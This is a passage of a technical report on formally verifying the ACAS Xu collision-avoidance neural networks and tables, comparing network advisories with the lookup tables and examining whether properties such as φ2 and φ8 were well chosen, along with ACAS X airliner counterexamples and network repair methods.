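The networks' advisories differ from the table's in 30 to 43% of the states where the table gives a turn. The percentages do not separate mild mismatches from serious ones. If the table has WL, an output of SL counts as wrong, and so does COC or a turn in the opposite direction. Boniol and colleagues picked the first network in each group, presumably the one with τ = 0, so φ8's network, with τ = 100, would not be among the five.

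Boniol and colleagues conclude that the networks are systematically weak where correct behaviour matters most for safety. But they used the standard tables, issued with the ACAS Xu standard (EUROCAE ED-275) in 2020, whereas the designers trained the networks on the earlier prototype table. The two also have different grids. The prototype table has 120 million states in total, and the networks use nine values of τ. The standard tables have ten values of τ and nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, or about 449 million altogether.

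Many of the 2026 test points must therefore be states that the networks never saw in training. The scores may also have changed, since the designers were already revising them during the compression research. Julian and colleagues report that the table produced too many split advisories (alerts interrupted by a COC before the threat had passed), so they switched to an updated table partway through their 2018 article. So even "the prototype table" can mean more than one set of scores, and anyone who checks a counterexample against it needs to know which version the network was trained to copy.

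The single large network matched 90 to 94% of the turns in its own table, compared with 57 to 70% for the small networks on the standard tables. Much of that drop could come from the change of table, the smaller networks, or the 2026 test's use of only one value of τ for each previous advisory. Finding out would require running the same five networks against the prototype table they were trained on. The 2026 figures do show how poorly the 2017 networks would serve as a replacement for the standard tables, but they don't measure compression error.

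Boniol and colleagues found that the standard table for a previous weak left (WL) advisory satisfies φ8, which is consistent with the 2017 explanation but doesn't confirm it. The direct evidence is still Katz and colleagues' comparison with the prototype table. Readers without that table can't repeat the comparison, but they can practice on similar cases using open stand-in systems with public tables.

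### When the network does better than the table

Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because it is continuous, so a disagreement between the two does not necessarily count against the network. They cite the 2016 paper, in which Julian and colleagues simulated about 1.5 million encounters with the table, with the single large network and with a different compression method called origami. Origami "folds" the table by merging parts that differ by no more than a set tolerance.

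| Version | States where the best advisory changed | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | none | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.0003 | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.003 | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Origami, tolerance 0.03 | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
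| Single large network | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The number of disagreements poorly predicts the number of near collisions. The version that changed almost 12% of the advisories had practically the same collision rate as the original. The version that changed 6% had a lower rate because it alerted more often. The network had the fewest near collisions and the fewest alerts.

One simulated encounter shows how this can happen. Both the table and the network issued a left-turn advisory, but the network did so slightly earlier because its alerting region extended a little beyond the area where the nearest grid point would trigger an alert. With the network, the ownship passed in front of the intruder. With the table, the ownship started turning too late, switched direction to try to pass behind the intruder, and had a near collision. A state-by-state comparison would count the network's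 early alert as an error.

Julian and colleagues warn that these encounters concentrate on near misses, so the lower alert rate may not hold for a broader range of traffic. There is also a problem with applying the result to φ8. It concerns the single large network, and N(2,9) belongs to an array of small ones. In 2018, Julian and colleagues tested their arrays of small networks against the updated table in 10 million encounters:

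| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| First array | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| Array trained without the COC penalty | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
| Array also trained with online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first array had about 25% more near collisions than the table. Only the last version did better than the table, and only slightly. If every encounter counts equally, it had about 1,451 near collisions compared with the table's 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance. The released networks are none of these versions, but they date from 2017, before the article describing the improved training, and nothing in these results suggests that they beat their table on average.

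Irfan and colleagues provide better support for small networks, although they studied ACAS sXu rather than ACAS Xu. They proved that their networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when vertical separation is lost, assuming one fixed pair of speeds, an intruder that flies straight and an ownship that turns exactly as advised. The same method could guarantee only 781 feet for the table. The analysis overestimates where the aircraft can go, so the true minimum distances may be larger for both.

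Average collision rates can't show whether the φ8 violation is a fault in the network, because a fault confined to a few overtaking encounters would barely change a rate measured over millions. Defending the network's advisory in a φ8 counterexample would require simulating that encounter with both the network and the table, and showing that the network's turn leaves more room between the aircraft. Katz and colleagues had the table and the simulations, and they still planned to retrain the network. Without such a test, it is reasonable to follow them and treat the violation as a fault in the network.

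## Checking whether the table breaks the property too

Looking up one state in the table shows whether the network reproduced that entry, but determining whether a perfect copy of the table would pass verification requires checking every entry in the property's region.

In 2026, Boniol and colleagues checked all ten properties from 2017 against the five standard tables, one for each previous advisory. The networks imitate a prototype table instead, so the results are only indirect evidence about that table.

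### Turning a table into diagrams

The researchers converted each table into binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram represents a yes-or-no question about a string of bits as a series of tests, each on one bit. A reader starts at the top and follows the branch for 0 or 1 at each test until reaching an answer. If two branches continue with the same tests, the diagram stores those tests once and both branches lead to them.

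The method has five steps:

1. Number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in bits. The tables have 10 values of τ and 12 of each speed, which take four bits each. They have 41 distances and 39 values of each angle, which take six bits each. A state is then a string of 30 bits.
2. For each advisory, collect the strings of all states where that advisory has the lowest score, and build a diagram that answers "yes" for exactly those strings.
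3. Check that every state belongs to one of the five advisories and that no state belongs to two.
4. For each property, build one diagram for the input region and another for the outputs that the property allows.
5. Intersect the diagrams to find the states inside the region whose advisory the property forbids. If the intersection is empty, the property holds at every grid point. If not, any string in it is a counterexample.

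Suppose, for example, that a table has only four distances, numbered 0 to 3, and its advisory is SL at distances 1 and 2 and COC at 0 and 3. In ordinary binary, 1 and 2 are 01 and 10, so the SL diagram has to test both bits. Boniol and colleagues use Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit, so 0 to 3 become 00, 01, 11 and 10. Distances 1 and 2 are now the only strings whose second bit is 1, so the diagram needs to test only that bit. If a property requires COC at distances 2 and 3, its region is the strings whose first bit is 1. The intersection of this region with the SL states contains one string, 11, so the property fails and distance 2 is the counterexample.

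Real advisories also fill large connected regions, which keeps the diagrams small. Each standard table takes 944 MB, and the program compiled from its diagrams takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB.

Thirty bits can form more than a billion strings, but each table has only about 90 million states. A mistake in the encoding could therefore produce a "counterexample" that corresponds to no state. Boniol and colleagues guarded against this by looking up their counterexamples in the original tables, and they report that all are genuine violations.

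Anyone with the tables could also check the verdicts without diagrams. In the researchers' own timings, one table lookup took 123 microseconds on average on a desktop computer, so going through all 90 million states of a table would take about three hours. This suggests that verifying the tables directly is feasible, although the researchers call it computationally prohibitive. A direct check could also use the scores, which the diagrams leave out.

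### Network and table verdicts side by side

The next table compares the verdicts on the networks, including the later corrections, with the verdicts on the standard tables. The fourth column covers only the previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues wrote each property.

| Property | Networks covered | Verdict on the networks | Tables for the same previous advisories | Tables for other previous advisories |
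| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | all 45 | holds | fails for COC, SL and SR; holds for WL and WR | none left |
| φ2 | the 36 with a previous turn | fails on about 33 | fails for SL and SR; holds for WL and WR | fails for COC |
| φ3 | 42 | holds | holds | none left |
| φ4 | 42 | holds | holds | none left |
| φ5 | N(1,1) | holds | holds | fails for WR and SR; holds for WL and SL |
| φ6 | N(1,1) | holds | holds | holds |
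| φ7 | N(1,9) | fails | holds | fails for WL and WR; holds for SL and SR |
| φ8 | N(2,9) | fails | holds | does not apply |
| φ9 | N(3,3) | holds | holds | holds |
| φ10 | N(4,5) | holds | holds | holds |

The table verdicts pass a sanity check based on left-right symmetry. φ1, φ2 and φ7 apply equally to an encounter and its mirror image, so each should have the same verdict for WL as for WR, and the same for SL as for SR, which is what the table shows. φ5 covers only intruders on the left, so its verdicts can differ between the two sides.

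Like φ8, φ7 fails on its network and holds in the table, but the table evidence is stronger for φ7. The φ7 region covers practically every input, so any measurement rounds to a grid point inside it. An aircraft that uses the COC table with nearest-point lookup would therefore never receive a strong turn at the values of τ that the check covered. For φ8, rounding can move a state out of the region, so the check misses some inputs. The φ7 violation on N(1,9) is probably a compression error too, but only a lookup in the prototype table could confirm it.

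This argument depends on which values of τ Boniol and colleagues checked. The paper doesn't give them, but its other verdicts provide some evidence. φ5 fails for two of the tables, so its region contains at least one grid point. All five tables have the same grid, and φ5 holds for the COC table, so that table's advisory must be SR at that point. This strong turn would have violated φ7 if the check had covered every τ. Since φ7 holds for the COC table, the researchers must have checked it only for some values of τ, presumably the large ones that the property describes.

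After a weak turn, however, the tables contain strong turns that φ7 forbids. If both checks used the same τ, the strong turns in the WL table must lie outside the region of φ8, which allows only COC and WL. A violation of φ7 in N(2,9) or N(3,9) isn't necessarily an error in the network, because the table may have a strong turn at the same state.

The φ5 failures are also outside the property's original scope. φ5 requires SR when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The tables satisfy it after COC, WL and SL, but not always after WR and SR, when the ownship is already turning right. The paper doesn't report which advisory the tables give instead. WR would be a mild violation because the ownship would still turn away from the intruder, but a left turn would be much more serious.

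### Whether proved properties fail in the tables

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the tables violate several properties that Reluplex verified on the networks. But when the networks and tables are compared on the same cases, this is true of φ1 at most. Reluplex proved φ5 only for a previous advisory of COC, and the table for that advisory also satisfies it. Reluplex never proved φ7, and it found violations of φ2 on most of the networks.

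They also write that Katz and colleagues verified the properties on a small subset of the networks without a clear explanation. That is true of φ5 to φ10, which each cover one network, but φ1 to φ4 each cover between 36 and 45. The wider check is still useful because it shows that a property written for one previous advisory may not suit another.

The φ1 result is also doubtful because the diagrams record only which advisory has the lowest score. That isn't enough to check φ1, which limits the COC score to 1,500, or φ2, which requires that COC not have the highest score. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams omit the scores and estimate that adding the lowest score would take about 15 more bits. They don't explain how they encoded φ1 and φ2.

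The most natural substitute is to require COC as the advisory. This would explain why φ1 and φ2 have identical verdicts for all five tables. The two properties have the same input region, so they become the same property if they also have the same output condition. With the real conditions, identical verdicts would be surprising, since the networks all satisfy φ1 and mostly violate φ2.

The opposite substitute, that the advisory must never be COC, doesn't fit the results. The researchers also tested a new property, which requires COC when the intruder is at least 8,500 feet directly behind, on a nearly parallel course and no faster than the ownship. This is an easy requirement, since such an intruder can't catch up. The new property holds in all five tables. Its region overlaps with φ2's, so if φ2 had forbidden COC, φ2 would have failed in every table.

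If the researchers did require COC, the verdicts mean different things for the two properties:

| Verdict on "the advisory is COC" | What follows for φ1 | What follows for φ2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| holds (WL, WR) | nothing, because the lowest score could still be above 1,500 | φ2 holds, unless all five scores are equal |
| fails (COC, SL, SR) | nothing, because COC could be second-best with a low score | nothing, because COC could be second-best |

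Replaying the counterexamples on the tables could show whether the tables break the property too, because the tables store the scores. But the paper doesn't report whether the replay compared scores or only advisories, and it prints none of the counterexamples. The limit of 1,500 also may not suit the standard tables, because Katz and colleagues chose it for networks trained on the prototype table.

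About 17 of the 18 networks with a previous WL or WR violate φ2, which means that they give COC the highest score, ranking it last, at some input. The standard tables for the same previous advisories seem to satisfy φ2 at every grid point in the region. The safest conclusion about φ2 is that, after these weak turns, either the networks depart badly from their table in that region or the prototype table had different scores. After SL and SR, the tables have at least some advisories other than COC for distant, slow intruders. That resembles the networks' tendency to repeat a previous turn, but it doesn't show that the tables ever rank COC last.

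The COC table also has advisories other than COC in this region, but the tables for a previous weak turn have none. One would expect the reverse, because the system is supposed to avoid ending an alert too early. Boniol and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and the actual states are worth examining before drawing conclusions from either verdict.

Even a clear failure in the table wouldn't explain a particular counterexample, because the table and the network may fail at different angles or different values of τ.

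### Regions with few or no grid points

A property also holds when its region contains no grid points, since the intersection in step 5 is then empty whatever the advisories are. This matters because some of the 2017 regions are much narrower than the gaps in the grid.

If the 39 values of each angle are evenly spaced from −π to π, they are about 0.165 radians apart. φ3 then includes only one value of θ (straight ahead) and one of ψ (exactly head-on), and φ4 also includes only one of each. Both properties limit the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The paper gives the number of distances but not the distances themselves. Forty-one evenly spaced values would be 1,519 feet apart, so this 300-foot range could easily fall between two of them. φ4 also limits the intruder's speed to a narrow range, 700 to 800 feet per second, and the grid has only 12 speeds.

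The failures help show which regions contain grid points. φ5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet, an even narrower range, and the researchers found counterexamples in it. The grid must therefore be finer close to the ownship, or they must have rounded the region's limits to nearby grid points. They must also have included the heading −π, which the 2017 definition of φ5 excludes by less than a millionth of a radian. φ6, φ9 and φ10 have the same limit, so the researchers probably included −π there too. φ1 and φ2 fail for three tables, so their region contains grid points in the other two as well.

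φ3 and φ4 remain uncertain. The COC table supposedly satisfies both, but N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), which the 2017 definitions exclude, apparently violate them. If the table check covered the same values of τ, the table and these networks disagree. If it left them out, there is no conflict. An empty region would also explain the result. Decision-diagram software can count the states in a region, so publishing that count beside each verdict would remove the doubt.

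### Counterexamples in the tables for airliners

Researchers found counterexamples in ACAS X tables before anyone checked the ACAS Xu tables. They studied the version for large manned aircraft, which gives vertical advisories such as "climb" or "do not climb" but no turn advisories. Designers build its table the same way as the ACAS Xu table, by optimising expected costs.

This table is much harder to check exhaustively, because the system interpolates between grid points instead of using the nearest one. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table has more than 29 million interpolation regions and at least half a trillion cases. Researchers therefore derived "safe regions" independently of the table. An advisory's safe region contains the encounters in which a pilot who follows the advisory in any permitted way will avoid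 a near mid-air collision (for airliners, coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, and then compared them with the table's advisories.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked 4,461,600 head-on encounters in a table from July 2014. In 44,306 of them, or about 1%, the advisory was outside its safe region. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. A different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

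The group then checked every grid point of a later version in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015). They counted a grid point as a counterexample only if it lay outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another advisory. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples among 648.6 billion grid points, or 2.3%. That percentage is a share of table entries, not flights, and many entries describe encounters that rarely happen.

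In one of these encounters, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and flying towards each other, with the intruder 1,200 feet higher. The ownship is climbing and the intruder descending, both at 3,000 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds. Ten seconds later they pass each other, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys and levels off, the intruder descends to almost the same altitude just as the aircraft meet, with 67 feet between them.

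The researchers traced this advisory mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began to improve those estimates. In a similar case, the developers had already found the problem through simulation and planned to fix it in a later version. They accepted some other counterexamples because the system is designed to avoid disruptive alerts early in an encounter and can strengthen or reverse an advisory later.

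The original safe regions assumed that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, so they counted many of these postponed alerts as unsafe. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues ran some of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), they therefore added a weaker test of whether a later advisory can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots react and how hard they climb or descend.

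Some of the remaining cases are hard to defend. In one, the intruder is 1,500 feet away, 300 feet above the ownship and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the current descent. Even the strongest descent the system can request later is slower than the intruder's, so the intruder catches up with the ownship from above. "Do not descend" or "climb" would have avoided this.

Not every counterexample under the weaker test is dangerous. The test fixes the later advisory at the start, but the real system can choose it after the pilot responds, so it can sometimes avoid a collision even when the test finds no safe advisory. The proofs also assume that the aircraft don't turn and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The 2021 work relaxes part of this model by treating the encounter as a game in which more than one participant can decide independently.

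This shows that a collision avoidance table can still have faulty entries after optimisation and years of testing, so an ACAS Xu table may be wrong when it disagrees with a sensible property. It doesn't show how often the ACAS Xu tables are wrong, because they advise turns instead of climbs and descents.

### How an optimised table comes to contain odd advisories

The table's expected costs average over everything that might happen next, whereas a property makes a demand of every state in its region. An invented example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and a turn advisory costs 1:

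| Advisory now | Cost of the alert | Chance of a near collision | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COC | 0 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| Turn | 1 | 0.02% | 1.2 |

The table's advisory is COC, although turning now would cut the risk by four-fifths. Most such encounters resolve themselves or leave time for a later alert, so the total penalty for alerting in all of them outweighs the penalty for the few collisions that an early turn would prevent. If the designers raised the penalty for near collisions, the advisory would change. The optimisation has worked as intended, and a property that requires a turn here conflicts with the penalties the designers chose.

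Some entries look odd because the choice of advisory barely affects the outcome. In φ5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and N(1,1) applies when vertical separation is already lost, so the encounter counts as a near mid-air collision. If every advisory carries the same collision penalty, only the small penalties for alerts and changes of advisory determine which one is chosen. This could explain why the tables' advisories after a right turn differ from those after a left turn, although Boniol and colleagues don't examine the cause.

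The same can happen at long range. In φ2's region, the aircraft are at least about 56,000 feet apart and close at no more than 1,260 feet per second, so they are at least 44 seconds from meeting. The ownship has plenty of time to turn later, so all five advisories should have similar collision costs. If the prototype table includes the 4,000-foot COC penalty, an extra cost of 15 could be enough to move COC from first place to last.

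This explanation is easy to test on a φ2 counterexample. With such a slow intruder, the penalty can apply only if the intruder is within about seven degrees of straight ahead. If the intruder is outside that range, something else must have raised the COC score.

Other odd entries come from errors in the model. The table divides time and distance into steps, and the "do not climb" example shows how a poor estimate of timing can turn a safe crossing into a near collision. The model's assumptions about pilots can also explain odd entries. Jeannin and colleagues note that an aircraft climbing or descending quickly may be more likely to level off than to continue. An advisory that suits the likely case can look wrong to someone who assumes straight flight.

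The repair depends on the cause. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three options with the ACAS X developers: penalising unsafe advisories very heavily in the optimisation, checking the final advisory and replacing it if necessary, or adding a penalty to the scores during flight. Changing the optimisation would mean computing a new table and retraining the network. The other two options work on the output, so engineers could add them without changing the network. However, the network's raw scores would still violate the property, and a verifier that tests the network alone would keep returning the same counterexample.

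## Deciding whether the property asked for too much

Even a counterexample that also occurs in the table may not be a fault, because the property itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues argued this about φ2, a property they had written themselves.

φ2 requires that COC never have the worst score when the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and far slower than the ownship. About 33 of the 36 networks with a previous turn violate this, and Katz and colleagues called the violations acceptable. Judging that claim takes some care because φ2 is easy to misread.

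### Three ways to require COC

A requirement about a distant intruder can take at least three forms: the network must issue COC (φ6 and φ10), must not score COC as the worst of the five advisories (φ2), or must keep COC's score below a fixed limit (φ1). The invented scores below, for a network used when the previous advisory was WL, show how an output can meet one form and violate another. Lower scores are better.

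| COC | WL | WR | SL | SR | Advisory issued | COC is best | COC is not worst (φ2) | COC is at most 1,500 (φ1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | COC | holds | holds | holds |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | WL | fails | holds | holds |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | WL | fails | fails | holds |
| 1,600 | 1,610 | 1,630 | 1,620 | 1,640 | COC | holds | holds | fails |
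| 1,600 | 1,580 | 1,610 | 1,590 | 1,620 | WL | fails | holds | fails |
| 1,600 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | WL | fails | fails | fails |

No other combination is possible, because COC can't be both best and worst unless all five scores tie.

Raising the COC score from 30 to 60 breaks φ2, but the aircraft gets WL either way. Adding 1,590 to every score in the top row breaks φ1, but the aircraft still gets COC. Neither property is closely tied to which advisory the aircraft gets, and φ1 is less closely tied to it than φ2.

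The real φ2 counterexamples look like the row that starts with 60. φ1 has the same input region and holds on all 45 networks, so the COC score in these counterexamples is at most 1,500 and the other four scores are lower. In each one, the network advises a turn for an intruder nine nautical miles away.

That turn is probably what φ2 was meant to prevent. Katz and colleagues list three kinds of requirement they tested, including that the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories. They don't assign each property to a kind, but φ2 fits this one best. However, φ2 expresses the aim poorly, because a network can issue an unnecessary turn everywhere in the region and still satisfy φ2 by ranking COC fourth.

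### Whether the order below the best advisory matters

If the system simply issued the advisory with the lowest score, it would make no difference whether COC came second or last. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, argue that the order does matter because the sensors are imperfect. The system has only a probability b(s) for each state s that the aircraft might be in, so it picks the advisory a with the best weighted total:

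weighted score of a = Σ b(s) · score(s, a)

An advisory that doesn't have the best score in the most likely state can still have the best score when all the possible states are considered. Leino and colleagues propose writing safety requirements as constraints on the order of the outputs, and nine of the ten 2017 properties fit that form. They exclude φ1, which limits the value of a score, because a network's exact scores are less meaningful than their order. They also reverse the sign of the scores so that the highest is best, but in this report the lowest is still best.

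Their argument supports looking beyond the top advisory, but not φ2 in particular. The weighted total uses the scores themselves, so two networks that rank the advisories in the same order can give different advisories. Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to a state F in φ2's region and 40% to a state G where COC is best. At G, COC scores 0 and WL scores 8. At F, WL scores 1, and the other turns are worse than WL in both states.

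| Network | COC score at F | Highest turn score at F | φ2 at F | Weighted COC | Weighted WL | Advisory issued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 | fails | 3.0 | 3.8 | COC |
| B | 12 | 4 | fails | 7.2 | 3.8 | WL |
| C | 12 | 13 | holds | 7.2 | 3.8 | WL |

Network A violates φ2 and still gives COC. Network C satisfies φ2 and gives a turn. The decision depends on how far COC is behind the best advisory at F, and any gap above about 5.3 tips it to WL. If the worry is about uncertain states, a limit on this gap would be a better requirement than φ2:

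COC score − lowest score ≤ g

Someone would have to choose g, but a verifier could check the resulting property as easily as φ2, and adding a constant to all the scores wouldn't change the result.

Leino and colleagues also enforce ordering constraints without retraining, by adding a final layer that reorders the outputs whenever they break a constraint. They prove that the layer keeps the network's top advisory whenever at least one permitted order has it on top. φ2 allows any of the five advisories to be on top, so a layer that enforced φ2 alone would never change the advisory for an exactly known state. It would remove every φ2 counterexample, but it could affect the aircraft only through the weighting or the costs that the system adds in flight.

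### The 2017 defence

Katz and colleagues defend the violations in one sentence, which contains roughly this argument:

1. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.
2. All the networks tested for φ2 have a previous turn.
3. They can therefore give a turn even when the intruder is far away.
4. This is acceptable behaviour.

They say that this was determined later, after Reluplex had found the violations. They don't say who decided it or on what evidence.

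There are good reasons for the bias. An aircraft that turns left and then right wastes the time spent on the first turn, and one that stops turning too early may have to start again. Julian and colleagues describe two cost terms that discourage such changes: the 4,000-foot COC penalty and the online cost that applies after a strong turn. So it is reasonable to expect some turns to continue after the danger has passed.

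But φ2 doesn't forbid continuing a turn. It forbids ranking COC below all four turns, including those in the opposite direction, and a bias towards repetition doesn't explain that. Suppose the previous advisory was WL and the intruder is so far away that every advisory has the same collision cost. With invented costs for alerting and for changing the advisory, the scores might be:

| Advisory | Cost of the alert | Cost of the change | Score |
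| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| COC | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SL | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| WR | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| SR | 2 | 6 | 8 |

WL is best, as the defence implies, but COC is second. If the designers multiplied the cost of every advisory change by ten, WL's lead would grow and COC would still be second. COC comes last only if some cost applies specifically to COC and exceeds the cost of a reversal.

The 4,000-foot penalty could explain why COC ranks last, but in φ2's region it applies only when the intruder is almost straight ahead. The online cost can't explain any of the violations, because the verifier examines the raw scores, before the system adds that cost.

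The results on individual networks also give the defence little support. N(4,5), which has a previous SL, violates φ2 but satisfies φ10, always giving COC in a region where the intruder is far away on the left. The same people wrote φ2 and φ10, so they evidently expected distance to outweigh the previous turn in at least some encounters. N(3,3) satisfies φ2, while N(3,2) and N(3,4), which have the same previous advisory and neighbouring values of τ, violate it. If a deliberate preference in the table put COC last, it would probably do so at all three values of τ (1, 5 and 10 seconds).

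Nearly tied scores are a more likely explanation for at least some of the violations. At this range the choice of advisory barely affects the risk of a collision, and training did little to make the networks keep the lower-ranked advisories in order. A small error could then move COC from second place to last. The violation would be a compression error with little effect on the aircraft, which is a different and better justification than the one given in 2017.

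φ2 was written only for networks with a previous turn, so if a previous turn is enough to excuse a violation, it excuses every possible violation of φ2. Someone who accepts this defence should withdraw or rewrite φ2 instead of keeping it and ignoring the results.

### Evidence that would justify relaxing φ2

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) includes one of the few pictures of a φ2 violation. It plots the worst-ranked advisory of N(2,1) around the ownship for the case where the previous advisory was WL and vertical separation is already lost. The ownship flies at 1,185 feet per second (about 700 knots) and the intruder at 7.5 feet per second (about 4 knots), so the intruder is almost stationary. COC is the worst-ranked advisory in part of the plot.

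At these speeds the aircraft are at least 47 seconds from meeting. If the ownship repeated WL throughout, it would turn by about 70 degrees. That turn is not in itself a collision risk, but it is a large detour to avoid an aircraft nine nautical miles away. The plot doesn't show whether the network would repeat WL, because it shows the worst advisory rather than the one the aircraft would get.

Several checks on a counterexample like this could support the 2017 defence or undermine it:

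| Check | Supports the defence | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which advisory has the lowest score | the previous turn | another turn, especially in the opposite direction |
| Scores in the prototype table at the same state | COC is last there too | COC is higher |
| Gap between COC and the best advisory | too small to change the advisory when states are uncertain | large |
| φ2 on networks with a previous COC | it holds | it fails |

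The lowest score is the quickest to check, since anyone with the five inputs can read it off the network's output. If N(2,1) gives WR or SR the lowest score in a φ2 counterexample, repetition can't be the reason. The defence could then fail for some counterexamples and hold for others, so one favourable example wouldn't show that it holds for all of them.

The nine networks whose previous advisory is COC offer the cleanest test, because their bias should favour COC and any φ2 violation among them needs another explanation. If the 2021 falsification study's total of 43 violations is right, at least seven are among these nine. That total is doubtful, but even one confirmed violation in this group would show that φ2 can fail when there is no previous turn to repeat.

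Katz and colleagues compared the networks with the prototype table for φ8. Doing the same for φ2 would have made their judgement much stronger. If the table also ranked COC last, they could have traced the ranking to a cost term and asked whether they still wanted that term. Without that comparison, their defence is a plausible guess by people who knew the system well.

### How later papers treated the violations

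Researchers who work on repair took the opposite view. Repair means changing a network's parameters until a verifier finds no more violations, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues call the region where N(2,1) ranks COC last "unsafe behavior according to" φ2. Boetius and colleagues chose φ2 for their experiments because more networks violate it than any other property. That makes φ2 a good test of a repair method but does not show whether the violations are dangerous. Neither group discusses the 2017 defence when describing its experiments.

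Boetius and colleagues report 34 repair cases for φ2. The number may come from *SpecRepair*, which used 34 networks, 33 for φ2 and one, N(1,9), for φ7. Its φ2 results leave out N(3,3), N(4,2) and N(5,3), the same three networks that other tools found safe.

The *SpecRepair* method searches for the input with the worst violation and retrains the network with an extra penalty for violating the property there. If the counterexample survives, the program doubles the penalty and trains again. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the whole region. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared this with three other methods. One of them, minimal modification, ran out of time on every ACAS Xu network it was given. The table shows how SpecRepair and the other two, nRepair and DL2, did on the 33 networks:

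| Method | Networks repaired for φ2 | Median agreement with the original advisory | Median error in the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996.1 |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.03 |

nRepair fixed the most networks and did the most damage. It tries to preserve only the top advisory, so the scores can change enormously. An average error of almost 2,000 would make them useless in a weighted total, which is the main reason to care about φ2 in the first place. By φ2's own standard, however, these 29 repairs are complete successes.

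SpecRepair's results suggest that small changes are enough to remove the violations. This fits the near-tie explanation, as does the paper's illustration of φ2, where the researchers enlarged one curve, apparently the margin, tenfold to make it visible. These results don't prove the explanation, because the error is averaged over a sample of the whole input space. φ2's region is a small part of that space, so the changes inside it could be much larger.

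None of these figures shows that a repaired network is closer to the table. The original training data isn't public, so both groups compared the repaired networks with the original networks. Boetius and colleagues used a grid of more than 24 million inputs for each network and removed the counterexamples before comparing. Removing them makes sense if the original outputs there were wrong, but if those outputs matched the table, the repair introduced errors at the inputs the comparison left out.

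The repair researchers can fairly reply that they showed their methods could enforce a published requirement and didn't set out to judge it. They can add that verification loses its purpose if engineers excuse violations after seeing them, since almost any failure has some plausible explanation. Supporters of the 2017 judgement can reasonably reply that a distant, almost stationary intruder poses no immediate threat, and that retraining a network to satisfy a badly chosen property could make it worse elsewhere. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "unsafe", which in verification usually means only that an output breaks the stated property. A φ2 violation is unsafe in that sense, but nobody has shown that it is unsafe for an aircraft. A count of violating inputs likewise doesn't show how many of them would be unsafe for an aircraft.

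### Whether the table or the specification is the ground truth

In 2026, after finding that the standard tables break some of the 2017 properties, Boniol and colleagues asked whether the ground truth of ACAS Xu should be the exact decision logic in the tables or a higher-level specification of what the system ought to do. They left the question open, although they called the tables the "ground-truth decision logic" in the same concluding section.

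There are good reasons to trust the tables over a property that conflicts with them. The networks are supposed to imitate the tables, and the tables come from an optimisation that balances collisions against unnecessary alerts across millions of states, which a one-line property can't do. But tables can contain faults, as the ones for airliners did. If we treat a table as right by definition, any property that conflicts with it must be wrong, and checking properties can never reveal a fault in the table.

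The argument for relying on a specification is that it states what people want from the system, independently of the model and penalties used to compute the table. Leino and colleagues apply this view in their correction layer, which enforces a constraint even when it conflicts with the correct answer in the data. This approach is only as good as the constraints, and the 2017 properties were not designed to override the data. The limits of φ2 are round numbers on the networks' scaled axes, and the researchers who wrote it set its result aside.

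Compression error is, by definition, measured against the table. But neither the table nor the 2017 list is enough to decide whether an advisory is acceptable. Both are attempts to express the same intentions, and when they disagree, someone has to go back to those intentions and work out which one fails to express them.

### How to revise a property

A revised property is convincing only if whoever wrote it could have defended it before seeing the results.

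1. **State the purpose in plain words.** For φ2 it might be: "The system should not start, strengthen or reverse a turn because of an intruder too far away to matter." The formula then has to match the words. In the new property that Boniol and colleagues tested, the description has a slower intruder "approaching the ownship from behind". A slower aircraft directly behind on the same course can't approach, so either the words or the speed limits need correcting.

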